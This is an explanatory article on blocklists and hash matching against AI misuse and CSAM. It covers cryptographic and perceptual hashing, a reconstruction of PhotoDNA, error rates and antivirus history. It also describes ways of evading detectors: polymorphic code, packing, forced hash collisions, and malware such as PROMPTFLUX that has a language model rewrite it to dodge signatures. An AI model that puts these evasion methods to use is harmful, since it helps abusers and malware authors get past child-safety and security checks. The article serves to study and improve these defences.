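# Known-bad lists and hash matching against AI misuse, and how they are evaded

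## What a known-bad list is and how matching works

A known-bad list, or blocklist, stores items that someone has already judged harmful, or short fingerprints of those items. Software compares new material with the list and acts when it finds a match. The method is much older than current AI systems. Antivirus programs search files for signatures, which are short patterns or values that each identify a known malicious file, and web browsers check addresses against lists of phishing sites. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, cites both as precedents for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is where platforms use this kind of matching most widely. Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of CSAM.

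Companies that build or host AI systems have adopted the method. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists hash matching and blocklists among the company's guardrails. Two other approaches don't use a list of harmful things. An allowlist permits only the items on it, and anomaly detection flags departures from normal use.

### The four parts

Every defence of this kind consists of a list, a function that turns an item into a fingerprint, a rule that decides whether two fingerprints match, and an action that follows a match. Meta's free matching tool, Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, is named after the last three. The list is the part that a small company can least easily make for itself. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that they need both matching technology and access to a list, and that not every supplier offers both.

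*Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, sets out all four parts as legal text. It deals with intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. The draft asks large search services for a list that covers a significant number of original items, is regularly updated and is protected against interference. They should use a suitable fingerprinting function, set the match rule to balance missed items against wrong matches, and review that balance at least every six months. The action depends partly on whether anyone had confirmed what the image showed when its fingerprint went onto the list. If nobody had, the first match must go to review. After that, a provider with enough confidence in its system may act on a match directly.

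Most shared lists hold fingerprints rather than the content itself. *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool* (Clegg, 2022) describes the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which member companies use to exchange fingerprints of terrorist images and videos without sharing the files. Fingerprints are small and quick to search, and most organisations cannot legally hold the originals of CSAM. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes the drawbacks of sharing only fingerprints. An outsider who isn't allowed to see the originals can hardly check whether an entry belongs on the list, so a mistaken or malicious entry can stay there unnoticed. There is also no known way to convert a list from one fingerprinting function to another, so a platform that wants to retire a weak function may have to rebuild its list from scratch.

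### Exact and approximate matching

The simplest match rule is equality between cryptographic hashes, which are fixed-length values that change completely if any bit of the file changes. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a hash function called SHA-256, which takes a file of practically any size and returns 256 bits.

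The SHA-256 hash of a text file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. If the first letter is capitalised, the hash begins 185f8db3, and 125 of its 256 bits are different. A list that contains only the first hash will not match the second file, though a reader would call the two files the same.

A figure close to half is expected. *SHA-1 and the Strict Avalanche Criterion* (2016) states that when one bit of the input flips, half of the output bits should change on average. The paper tested SHA-1, an older function from the same standard, and found that it followed this closely after its first 24 rounds of internal mixing. Two unrelated files also differ in about half of their hash bits, so an investigator can't judge how similar two files are by counting the differences between their cryptographic hashes. NIST's *Approximate Matching* points out that the files may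 be unrelated or may differ by a single bit.

Approximate matching gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no answer. For images and video, the usual tool is a perceptual hash, a fixed-length value computed so that copies that look alike get similar values. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a well-known example. Ofcom's overview describes a simplified version in which the software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, and the digits in a row form the hash, in this case 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

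Suppose someone saves that picture again at lower quality, and two squares close to the average tip over from 0 to 1. The fingerprints of the two versions now differ in 2 places out of 25. A rule that tolerates up to 3 differences still treats them as the same picture. That tolerance is the matching threshold, the distance or similarity at which two fingerprints count as the same item. In symbols, with H for the hash function, D for the list and d for the distance between two fingerprints, a new item x matches if

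d(H(x), h) ≤ ε for at least one h in D,

where ε is the threshold. Exact matching is the case where ε is zero and H is a cryptographic hash.

The toy version also shows why the length of the fingerprint matters. If the 25 digits of an unrelated picture behaved like coin tosses, they would differ from a given entry in 3 places or fewer about once in 12,800 tries. With a list of a million entries, that would produce about 78 wrong matches for every picture. Functions in use produce longer fingerprints (64 bits for the simplest that Ofcom describes), and real pictures are less random than coin tosses.

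Approximate matching also works on files other than pictures. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014) sorts the methods by what they compare: raw bytes, the internal structure of a file format, or features closer to what a person perceives. Byte comparison works on any file but does badly on media. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) notes that changing the encoding settings can leave a photograph looking the same while producing completely different binary content.

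Tolerant matching also takes more computing time. Breitinger and colleagues give the usual number of steps needed to look up an item in a list of n entries. Looking up an exact hash in a suitable table takes roughly one step however long the list is, and searching a sorted list takes about log₂ n steps, or 20 for a million entries. If the list can't be sorted or indexed, the software must compare the new item with all million entries.

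### Errors, and changes made on purpose

A false positive is harmless material that the system flags. A false negative is harmful material on the list, or a copy of it, that the system fails to flag. Harmful material that nobody has listed yet does not count as a false negative, because the matcher worked correctly and the list was incomplete.

Loosening the match threshold catches more harmful material but also flags more harmless material. In a hypothetical scan of a million images, 100 of them copies of listed items, a strict threshold flags 70 of the copies and 10 harmless images, while a looser one flags 90 copies and 210 harmless images. The looser threshold raises recall, the share of harmful material that the system catches, from 70% to 90%, but lowers precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, from 88% to 30%. Services commonly face this tradeoff and rely on human reviewers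 to catch many of the false matches. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises providers that tune for recall or rely on unverified entries to have people check a larger proportion of matches.

Files can change without anyone trying to evade a detector. Phones and websites recompress pictures, convert formats and add small logos, and people reword texts when they pass them on. Ofcom's overview reports that perceptual hashes generally cope very well with everyday handling of images, but that editing software can alter an image so that it still looks similar to a viewer while known hash functions no longer treat it as similar. A test on recompressed photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will detect deliberate evasion.

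Evasion means deliberately changing harmful material so that it keeps its use or meaning but the system no longer flags it. The reverse attack is a forced collision, in which someone alters one item so that its fingerprint matches that of a different item. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a variant in which the attacker tampers with an item before it enters the list, so that the new entry will later match an innocent picture. The paper proposes human review of matches as the remedy. Collisions also happen by chance, when two quite different images get the same perceptual hash. An attacker with access to the list may also add or delete entries.

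How alarming a published attack is depends on what the attacker knew. NIST (2025) describes a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit items and observe the answers. Gray-box attacks lie between. For perceptual hashing, *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the hash function, the similarity measure, the threshold and any added defence, but cannot change them. Researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that can happen. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a test that got past the defence. An attacker who knows less may not achieve the high rate found in a white-box test.

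Keeping the hash function and its settings secret protects the system, but it also keeps out researchers who might find and fix faults. Secrecy is harder to maintain when matching runs on the user's own device, because a skilled person can reverse-engineer the software. Ofcom said in 2022 that there was little evidence on whether attacks shown in the laboratory would work at scale against real systems.

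### Where lists sit around an AI system

Developers can first use a list to filter training data, removing images that match known illegal ones and skipping websites known to host them. This filtering can miss some material. According to a 2024 NIST report on synthetic content, the developers of LAION-5B, a widely used public collection of captioned images, tried to remove sexually explicit and harmful content, but some CSAM remained.

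Once the model is in use, a keyword blocklist stops generation when a prompt contains a forbidden term. Fingerprinting is better suited to uploads than to prompts, since users may upload files that have circulated for years. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company compares uploads with known CSAM from its own child safety team or from the library of Thorn, a child-protection organisation. It also uses a classifier, a model trained to recognise what an image shows, to find material that is not on any list.

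A newly generated output has no earlier copy to match, so filters at the point of generation mostly rely on classifiers. If someone later confirms that a generated image is abusive, its hash can go into a shared database, and every participating platform can then catch further copies. NIST reports that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has started adding AI-generated CSAM to its hash database. A generator can also embed a watermark, a hidden signal that a detector can later use to recognise the output.

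The weights of a trained model, the numbers that make it up, are data like any other, so a hosting site can in principle also compare an uploaded model with fingerprints of models it has already removed.

### How much a list can stop

Three conditions must hold before a list stops a harmful item: the item passes through a scan, the list already contains it, and the version that arrives still matches. This gives a simple chain:

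**share of harmful items stopped = share scanned × share of those already listed × share of those that still match**

Suppose the three shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Of 1,000 harmful items, the defence scans 900, 540 of those are on the list, and 432 of those still match, so it stops about 43%. It misses 100 items because nobody scanned them, 360 because nobody had listed them and 108 because someone had altered them. The figures are illustrative and assume that effective action follows every match, but they show that the matcher's quality alone is a weak guide to how much the defence stops. A perfect matcher would raise the share stopped only to 54%, whereas a complete list with the original matcher would raise it to 72%.

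Private and local use lower the first share. A person who runs an open model at home sends nothing through a company's scanner. NIST observes that open-source image generators include prompt filters less often than hosted services do, and that users can bypass those filters more easily. Hosted services have gaps too. Park (2024), an OpenAI policy head, told two US senators that the company checked all image uploads against the hashes of Take It Down, a removal service for sexual images of minors, except for customers who met strict conditions for exemption. In June 2026, Sexton complained that companies in the European Union lacked a clear legal framework for voluntarily scanning private communications.

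New material lowers the second share. Pooling helps because an image found by one company becomes known to all the others, and Clegg argues that a shared database improves with every company that joins. Not every company can join, because private organisations run most of the databases and some charge fees or set conditions that a small firm may not meet.

Alteration, accidental or deliberate, lowers the third share. This share is the easiest of the three to measure in a laboratory, where researchers can change known images and count how many still match, but such tests don't measure the other two. Read literally, the definition of recall in Ofcom's draft is broader, because it includes all the target content that the technology analysed, whether listed or not. It still excludes content that never reached the scanner.

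Despite these losses, lists have advantages, which are largely practical. An exact lookup takes almost no computing time, and even an approximate one needs no large model. A match can be explained by pointing to one entry on the list. The software makes no judgment about new content, because a person or organisation made that judgment when adding the entry. Lists work well for material that people share repeatedly. Sexton notes that some abuse images have circulated for decades, in volumes that human moderators could not handle alone. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends hash matching to certain providers and finds evidence that it works for intimate images shared without consent. It sets StopNCII.org, the leading outside database, as the minimum standard for the list those providers use.

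## What antivirus signatures showed about known-bad lists

Antivirus companies have kept known-bad lists since their industry took off in the early 1990s, and malware writers have altered their files to evade those lists. No other kind of known-bad list has such a long record of deliberate evasion.

### How a signature is made and used

To make a signature, an antivirus company first needs a sample of the malware, which may come from an infected customer, another company or VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. Analysts confirm that the sample is malicious and choose a signature for it, either a hash of the whole file or a run of bytes that harmless programs are unlikely to contain. The company sends the signature to its customers in an update, and the scanner on each machine checks files for it, usually when a file arrives or is about to run.

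*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the first formal study of the subject, gives a toy example of a virus that marks every program it infects by putting the number 1234567 in the first line. A protective program only has to read that line and refuse to run any file that contains the number. Cohen adds that an attacker who knew about the check could use a different number.

A longer signature is less likely to turn up in harmless files, but it is easier to evade, because a small change to any part of the code it covers prevents a match. While Christodorescu and Jha were writing *Testing Malware Detectors* (2004), an antivirus program mistakenly quarantined a draft that contained a table of virus signatures. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, identifies the underlying weakness: pattern matching checks the text of a program but not what its instructions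 do.

Malware writers evaded signatures by making copies of the same malware look different. A polymorphic virus encrypts its harmful part differently in each copy and decrypts it only when it runs. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own instructions each time it copies itself, changing the code but not its effect. Packing wraps an existing program in a compressed or encrypted shell that unwraps it in memory, and an attacker can make a new shell for every victim. The file on disk then matches no entry on the list, even though the program that runs may be years old.

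### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen proved that no detector can recognise every virus. In his argument, which also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he defines a virus as a program that inserts a copy of itself, possibly changed, into other programs.

1. Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D finishes in a finite time and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
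2. A programmer can then write a program P that contains D and runs it on P itself.
3. If D answers "virus", P does nothing more. P infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program. P is a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. D gives a wrong answer about P in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Cohen's second proof is closer to what a known-bad list is meant to do. It concerns a checker for whether two programs are equivalent versions of the same virus. Each of two versions runs the checker on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the result is "different", neither prints anything, so they behave alike. The checker is therefore wrong in both cases. In a review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include matching malware samples against a set of templates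 among the problems that no algorithm can solve in general.

These proofs apply only to detectors that must be right about every possible program. They don't rule out a detector that may make mistakes. As a trivial example, one that flags every program never misses a virus. Cohen considered accepting both false alarms and misses in order to catch a large number of viruses. He observed that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and for any particular scheme, some virus can evade it. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) discusses a later result that qualifies the first observation, which is that some viruses change form in such a way that no error-free program can catch all their forms. These viruses are called undetectable, though a company can still list any single copy that it captures.

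Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The proofs don't predict how often a scanner will be wrong about the files people actually receive, so that error rate has to be measured.

### An early test on altered viruses

Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial virus scanners from the early 2000s. They collected eight viruses written in Visual Basic and checked that every scanner recognised the originals. Their software then generated between 31 and 5,592 altered versions of each virus that kept its original behaviour. Depending on the virus, the altered files were on average between about the same size as the original and a little over twice as large. They had only black-box access to the scanners.

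Twelve pairings of a virus with a scanner have both a reported signature length and a reported miss rate. In five of these, the signature covered the whole text of the virus, and the scanner missed 75% to 100% of the altered versions. In the other seven, the signature covered at most 41% of the text, and the scanner missed 5% to 85%. Miss rates for the shorter signatures presumably varied so widely because some signatures relied on lines that the alterations left unchanged and others did not.

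The test included no harmless files, so it can't show how many false positives the shorter signatures would have caused. The paper warns against using the results to rank the three products. It also reports that secrecy often failed to protect the signatures, because a scanner's verdicts alone were enough to work out which one it was using.

### Delay

Known-bad lists miss new threats as well as altered ones, because a company must find a threat before it can list it. The delay in listing is easiest to see with phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another trusted service to collect passwords. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox, stores the addresses of such sites as SHA-256 hashes.

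Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months and revisited them every half hour. The addresses came from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Google's list included only 18.4% of them. The average delay before listing was 4.5 days, but the median was 5.8 hours, because a minority of listings came very late. Half of all the sites were gone within about 5.5 hours of appearing in the feed.

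The paper also reports that 83.93% of sites were already down before Google detected them, but it explains this figure in more than one way. One passage applies it to Google's detections, while another compares site takedowns with the average delay of 108.7 hours. The medians seem to fit the second reading better, since the sites Google listed stayed up for a median of 7.9 hours. The low coverage of 18.4% may partly reflect how little two separately compiled lists overlap, since Google doesn't belong to the Working Group and has no access to its data.

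Even a delay of hours matters when victims arrive early. PhishLabs, a security company, cites a study in which the average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and the site appeared on industry blocklists nearly nine hours after the first victim visited.

Google has shortened one part of the delay by checking sites against the list on its own servers. Browsers used to download a new copy of the list every 30 to 60 minutes, but Google had found that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. According to KnowBe4's *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*, Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts. The 10-minute figure is far below the lifespans that Lee and colleagues measured, probably because the two count different sites. A live check also doesn't shorten the time Google needs to find a malicious site.

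Security products differ widely in how much they catch. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), two products blocked 95% of 250 working phishing addresses and another blocked 38%. None of the three raised a false alarm on 250 clean addresses.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Defenders can choose which indicators (traces by which they can recognise an attack) to put on a list, and some make more work for the attacker than others. David Bianco, a security analyst, ranked them in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). The table runs from the bottom of the pyramid to the top.

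| Indicator | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Change any bit of the file |
| IP addresses | Switch to another address, which takes very little effort |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to become visible everywhere |
| Traces in network traffic or on a machine | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure it |
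| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn new ways of working |

Hashes are at the bottom even though Bianco calls them the most accurate kind of indicator. They change so easily, and there are so many of them, that they may often not be worth tracking. Bianco puts fuzzy hashes, which give similar values for similar files, at the level of tools, along with antivirus signatures that survive moderate changes to a file. By the same reasoning, perceptual hashes belong well above cryptographic ones.

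The pyramid is a practitioner's judgment, not based on measurements of attackers' effort. It also assumes that the opponent notices the block and responds. An exact hash works well against someone who forwards an old file unaltered.

### What antivirus became

Antivirus companies began to look for signs of malware that are harder for attackers to change than a file's bytes. Behaviour monitoring detects and stops harmful actions, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in quick succession, whatever the program's bytes look like. A sandbox is an isolated test machine where the company can run a suspicious file first to see what it does. Cloud lookup checks a file against the company's servers, so the scanner doesn't have to wait for the next update. Reputation systems use a file's age, its publisher and the number of other computers that have it. This makes polymorphism a disadvantage for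 the attacker, because a program that exists on only one machine is suspicious for that reason. Companies also train models on large collections of harmless and malicious files to estimate whether a new file is dangerous. Some organisations go further and allow only approved programs to run.

These methods also make mistakes. Cohen had already pointed out in 1987 that a system reporting unusual activity needs a threshold, and that a virus whose author knows the threshold can stay below it.

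Antivirus products kept signatures as a first layer of detection that takes little compute. Old malware keeps circulating, and a scanner that recognises it from a hash doesn't have to run it in a sandbox.

### Malware written or altered by AI

Language models make it easier to produce a version that nobody has seen before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code, probably to evade signatures. One variant was meant to do so every hour. PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment. Its author had disabled the self-updating function, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. However, a Russian state-backed group did use another piece of malware, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It obtained its commands from a language model while running, so the file did not contain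 them for a scanner to find.

By May 2026 the same group had reported more cases. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, used against Ukrainian organisations, that hid their purpose among harmless code written by a language model. One contained 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Google was also still using known-bad matching. Its Play Protect service automatically blocked known versions of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Gemini to operate the victim's phone.

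SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which an intruder used an AI-written script to map a company's network. Signature-based antivirus was ineffective against the script because it was a one-off. But the rest of the intrusion, which started with stolen login details, followed a familiar pattern that behaviour monitoring could detect.

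The largest count so far suggests that most AI-linked malware has not reached victims. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found only 12 of them on computers that its software protected. About 97% existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal. McBroom concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, so behavioural detection still catches it. This is a vendor's account of its own products, and the count would exclude any malware they missed. The data do not fully support the headline of Kovacs (2026), *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, because 12 in 405 is the share of collected samples found on one company's customers' machines, not the share of attacks that succeed.

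AI may change the middle of Bianco's pyramid. The ranking is based on the assumption that an attacker needs substantial time to replace a tool, but an intruder who can generate a working script for each job loses less when defenders learn to recognise the last one.

### Programs, pictures and prompts

Delay is also a problem for lists of harmful media, but how serious it is depends on how long an item stays in use. Phishing sites often disappear within hours, so a listing that takes a day may protect almost nobody. A day's delay matters much less for an abuse image that circulates for decades.

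Altering malware differs from altering a picture because malware must still run. A careless change can break it, and a defender can execute the altered file and watch what it does. But a program can carry its own decryption routine, so its stored bytes can change almost completely without affecting the result. A picture only needs to look the same to a person. Small changes almost anywhere in it don't spoil it, so exact hashes are as fragile for pictures as they are for malware. A picture that someone can view directly must still look much like the original, though, which gives approximate matching something stable to measure. Cohen's proofs also don't apply to still pictures, because a picture cannot run the detector and do the opposite of what it predicts.

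Prompts resemble malware in that they have to work on a machine. An altered prompt must still make the model respond as the attacker wants, and a defender can test this by running the prompt and examining the output. Prompts also resemble pictures, because many different versions carry the same meaning. Cohen wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation". A defender can interpret a program with a computer identical to the one it targets, but pictures are interpreted by human viewers, whose judgment matching software can only approximate.

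## How perceptual hashes recognise known images

With perceptual hashing, one list entry can match most of the copies of a picture that circulate online. Services that look for CSAM have relied mainly on PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Farid (2019) told a US House committee in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received in 2018.

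### From picture to fingerprint

PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash all work in the same four steps. The software normalises the picture so that its original size no longer matters, extracts features from it, encodes them as a hash with a fixed number of bits, and compares that hash with those on the list.

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructs it from partial descriptions:

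1. **Normalise.** The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. **Extract.** It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping blocks of 6 by 6 pixels. Within each block it measures how brightness changes from one pixel to the next, and adds up the increases and the decreases separately, once horizontally and once vertically. That gives four sums per block.
3. **Encode.** Each sum becomes a whole number from 0 to 255, and anything larger counts as 255. The 36 blocks give 144 numbers of 8 bits each, or 1,152 bits.
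4. **Compare.** The usual measure is the Euclidean distance between two hashes x and y, and the pictures match if it falls below a threshold:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

Two hashes can be at most 3,060 apart. If each of the 144 numbers in a hash shifted by 12.5, the distance would be 150. Researchers often test thresholds of 150 and 175, but Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold or distance measure it uses.

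Shrinking the picture removes most of the fine detail that compression alters, so recompressed copies have similar hashes. But it also leaves only 676 pixels for telling different pictures apart. The hash also carries less information than 1,152 bits could, because its 144 numbers are not evenly spread. In 160,000 varied photos, Steinebach found that they averaged about 64, compared with 127.5 for an even spread, and that blocks in the middle of a picture tended to have higher values than blocks at the edge.

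PDQ, which Meta released as open-source software in 2019, first turns a picture grey and shrinks it. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform then expresses the picture as a mixture of light and dark patterns, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps the broad patterns, which describe the layout, and turns each into one bit depending on whether its strength is above or below the median. The resulting hash has 256 bits, and the distance between two hashes is the number of bits in which they differ. PDQ also calculates a quality score, which is low for pictures with large blank areas because their hashes are more likely to match those of unrelated pictures by chance.

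Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 to check photos that users uploaded to iCloud. A neural network first turns each image into a descriptor, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar images. A second stage then converts the descriptor into 96 bits. The descriptor can be pictured as an arrow, and each bit records which side of a fixed plane it points to. If the planes were random, two arrows θ degrees apart would differ in any given bit with probability θ/180.

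Requiring identical hashes is therefore a strict test. By this formula, arrows one degree apart agree on all 96 bits 59% of the time, and arrows two degrees apart 34% of the time. Apple dropped its scanning plan after criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

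None of the three functions identifies what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photos of different hamburgers may.

### How an image gets onto a list

According to *All-time hash data* from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), assessors view every abuse image that the IWF's analysts find, grade its severity under British sentencing guidelines and record what it shows. A separate quality assurance team reviews the assessments. The IWF also takes in images from the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database, and its assessors grade those before adding them.

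Age is often difficult to judge. The IWF must be certain that a person is under 18 before it asks a website to remove a picture, and assessors may not be able to tell this from a picture of a 16- or 17-year-old. Police information can confirm the age of victims whom investigators have already identified.

At the end of 2025 the IWF list held 3,224,085 hashes, 3,049,074 of images and the rest of videos. Assessors had examined 514,831 items that year and added 317,101 new hashes, so the list grew by about a tenth. Fifty-four member organisations subscribed to it. NCMEC keeps another large list, and there is also an international police database. Published sizes are hard to compare. For example, Steinebach mentions a total of 29 million hashes that mixes cryptographic, image and video hashes, so the same picture may be counted more than once.

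Ofcom says shared lists are commonly set up so that many companies can query them but only a few especially trusted bodies can edit them. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn have told the European Commission that their own analysts also review items linked to hash databases or check the quality of existing hashes.

### How well PhotoDNA matches edited copies

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA under normal use, with no attacker. He took 2,000 photos of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses and made recompressed and resized copies of each. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched 98.7% to 98.8% of these copies to their originals, and at 175 it matched 99.55%. He repeated the test with a more varied set of 40,000 photos. Judging from his published distances, about 98.3% of lightly recompressed copies were within 150 of the original and 99.2% were within 175. Some other everyday edits moved the hash much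 further, so these figures do not apply to every edit.

He also looked for false matches. No two of the 2,000 cheerleader photos were within 200 of each other. He then picked 600 photos at random from a collection of 160,000 and compared each with all the rest. The closest pair, 50 apart, were a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photo. The next closest pair, 221 apart, appeared to come from the same series.

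Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise. But he calls his experiments minimal compared with practical use. A service might check billions of images a day against a larger list, and he says it may then need a lower threshold.

### A test on 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven presented a much larger test at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They ran PhotoDNA and NeuralHash as black boxes on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces from a public collection, and compared every photo with every other. They chose faces because they are common both in abuse images and on phones. Nobody had altered the photos to force a match.

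The collection contained at least 4,629 near-duplicates, images that should match another image in the set. The researchers counted a match between perceptually different photos as false and resolved unclear cases in the functions' favour.

| Function and match rule | False matches | Photos hashed before the first false match | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | about 131,000 (2¹⁷) | 24.1% |
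| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | about 25,000 (2¹⁴·⁶) | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | 12 | about 70,000 (2¹⁶·¹) | 64.7% |

The miss rates differ slightly from those calculated from the paper's counts (66.3% for NeuralHash, for example), but not by enough to matter here.

NeuralHash produced a false match after far fewer images than its length would suggest. If its 96 bits were evenly distributed and independent, the first false match should come after about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion. For faces, 30 of the bits took one value much more often than the other, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that this alone would lower the expected number only to 2⁴³·⁵. Most of the remaining gap must come from bits that vary together, because a bit that can largely be predicted from another adds little information.

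The researchers also hashed an equally large set of pictures without people and found no false matches for either function. NeuralHash's bits behaved almost ideally on that set. Faces are probably harder to tell apart because frontal portraits share a layout, with a light oval in the middle and dark areas in similar places. Heavily blurring the face photos removed more of the differences between them and raised NeuralHash's false matches from 12 to 270. A newer version that Apple began shipping on Macs around the end of 2023 also gave 12 on sharp photos, but more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

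Apple acknowledged the problems and told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. Talks with Microsoft were continuing. The researchers say their PhotoDNA figures are accurate for the version now in use.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge most of the study's limits. They had no access to real CSAM, and concede that error rates on it may be somewhat lower. The celebrity photos are mostly frontal portraits, and more than 70% show white people. The NeuralHash test also counted only identical hashes, whereas Apple's documents indicate that its system would accept near matches too, which would reduce misses and add false matches. Ofcom's 2022 overview had already reproduced an exact NeuralHash collision between unaltered images from a public collection, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their paper as the first to show such collisions.

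### Copies and separate photographs

At the same thresholds, PhotoDNA missed about 1% of copies in Steinebach's tests and about a fifth of near-duplicates in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's face test. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their result as contradicting Steinebach's, but much of the difference may come from what each study counted as a duplicate.

Every copy in Steinebach's test was made from the original file. The near-duplicates in the face test included identical images, images with a different colour filter, and pairs that the paper labels "very close pose", which are separate photographs taken perhaps a second apart. Steinebach discussed similar hashes for two shots from a series as collisions, whereas the face test counted such a pair as a miss if the hashes were too far apart.

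The paper does not report how many of the 4,629 near-duplicates were separate photographs. As a rough estimate, 23% would have to be separate photographs to produce the reported miss rate, if PhotoDNA matches 98.7% of true copies at a threshold of 150 and no separate photographs. If it matches half of the separate photographs, the share rises to 47%. Either share seems possible. Some pairs may also differ by edits of a kind that Steinebach found harder to match than recompression.

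Steinebach's figures are more relevant to a service looking for copies of a listed file, at least for the edits he tested. An investigator using one listed picture to find others taken at the same moment should expect to miss many of them.

The two studies' false-match results are also compatible. Steinebach's larger search compared about 96 million pairs of photos (600 × 159,999), while the face test compared about 20 billion. Even at the rate measured on faces with a threshold of 175, 96 million pairs would produce only 0.16 false matches on average, so it is unsurprising that he found none.

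### The claim of one error in 50 billion

Public discussion of PhotoDNA usually cites a false-positive rate of 1 in 50 billion, a number that seems to have begun as a target. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote an article by Farid that lists requirements Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008. Two of these were that the technology should wrongly classify an image as child pornography no more than once in 50 billion, and that it should classify at least 99% correctly.

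In his 2019 testimony, Farid called the same number PhotoDNA's "expected error rate" and described no test. In the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), the interviewer read out the 2008 requirements and called them "set up to fail". Farid agreed, and added that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time "and even today". He then said that companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he may have been talking about recognising any abusive image, known or new. Otherwise the remark is hard to reconcile with his testimony.

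The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on the law that lets messaging services scan voluntarily for CSAM, presents the figure as an estimate "on the basis of testing" and cites only the testimony for it. Steinebach found an even more favourable claim, which he attributes to NCMEC, of fewer than 1 false positive in a trillion. He suspects that this claim mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

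An error rate of 1 in 50 billion could apply to each comparison between an upload and a list entry, or to each upload. If it applies to each comparison, the chance that an upload matches falsely grows with the length of the list. With 3 million entries, about 1 upload in 17,000 would match falsely, or 60,000 in every billion. If it applies to each upload, whatever the length of the list, a service that receives a billion images a day would get one false match about every 50 days.

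The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image", which suggests the second meaning. Farid's testimony also suggests it, because he contrasted the figure with a classifier that was wrong about one image in ten. But he never said which meaning he intended.

At a threshold of 150, the face test produced one false match in about 20 billion pairs. This is compatible with the claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion if the claim is per pair, even for faces, because a test of that size would then produce at least one false match about a third of the time. At 175, the rate was about 1 in 600 million pairs, roughly 80 times the claimed rate. If the claim is per upload, with each upload checked against a list of millions, it fails for face photos at both thresholds, provided that the listed images resemble the ones in the test.

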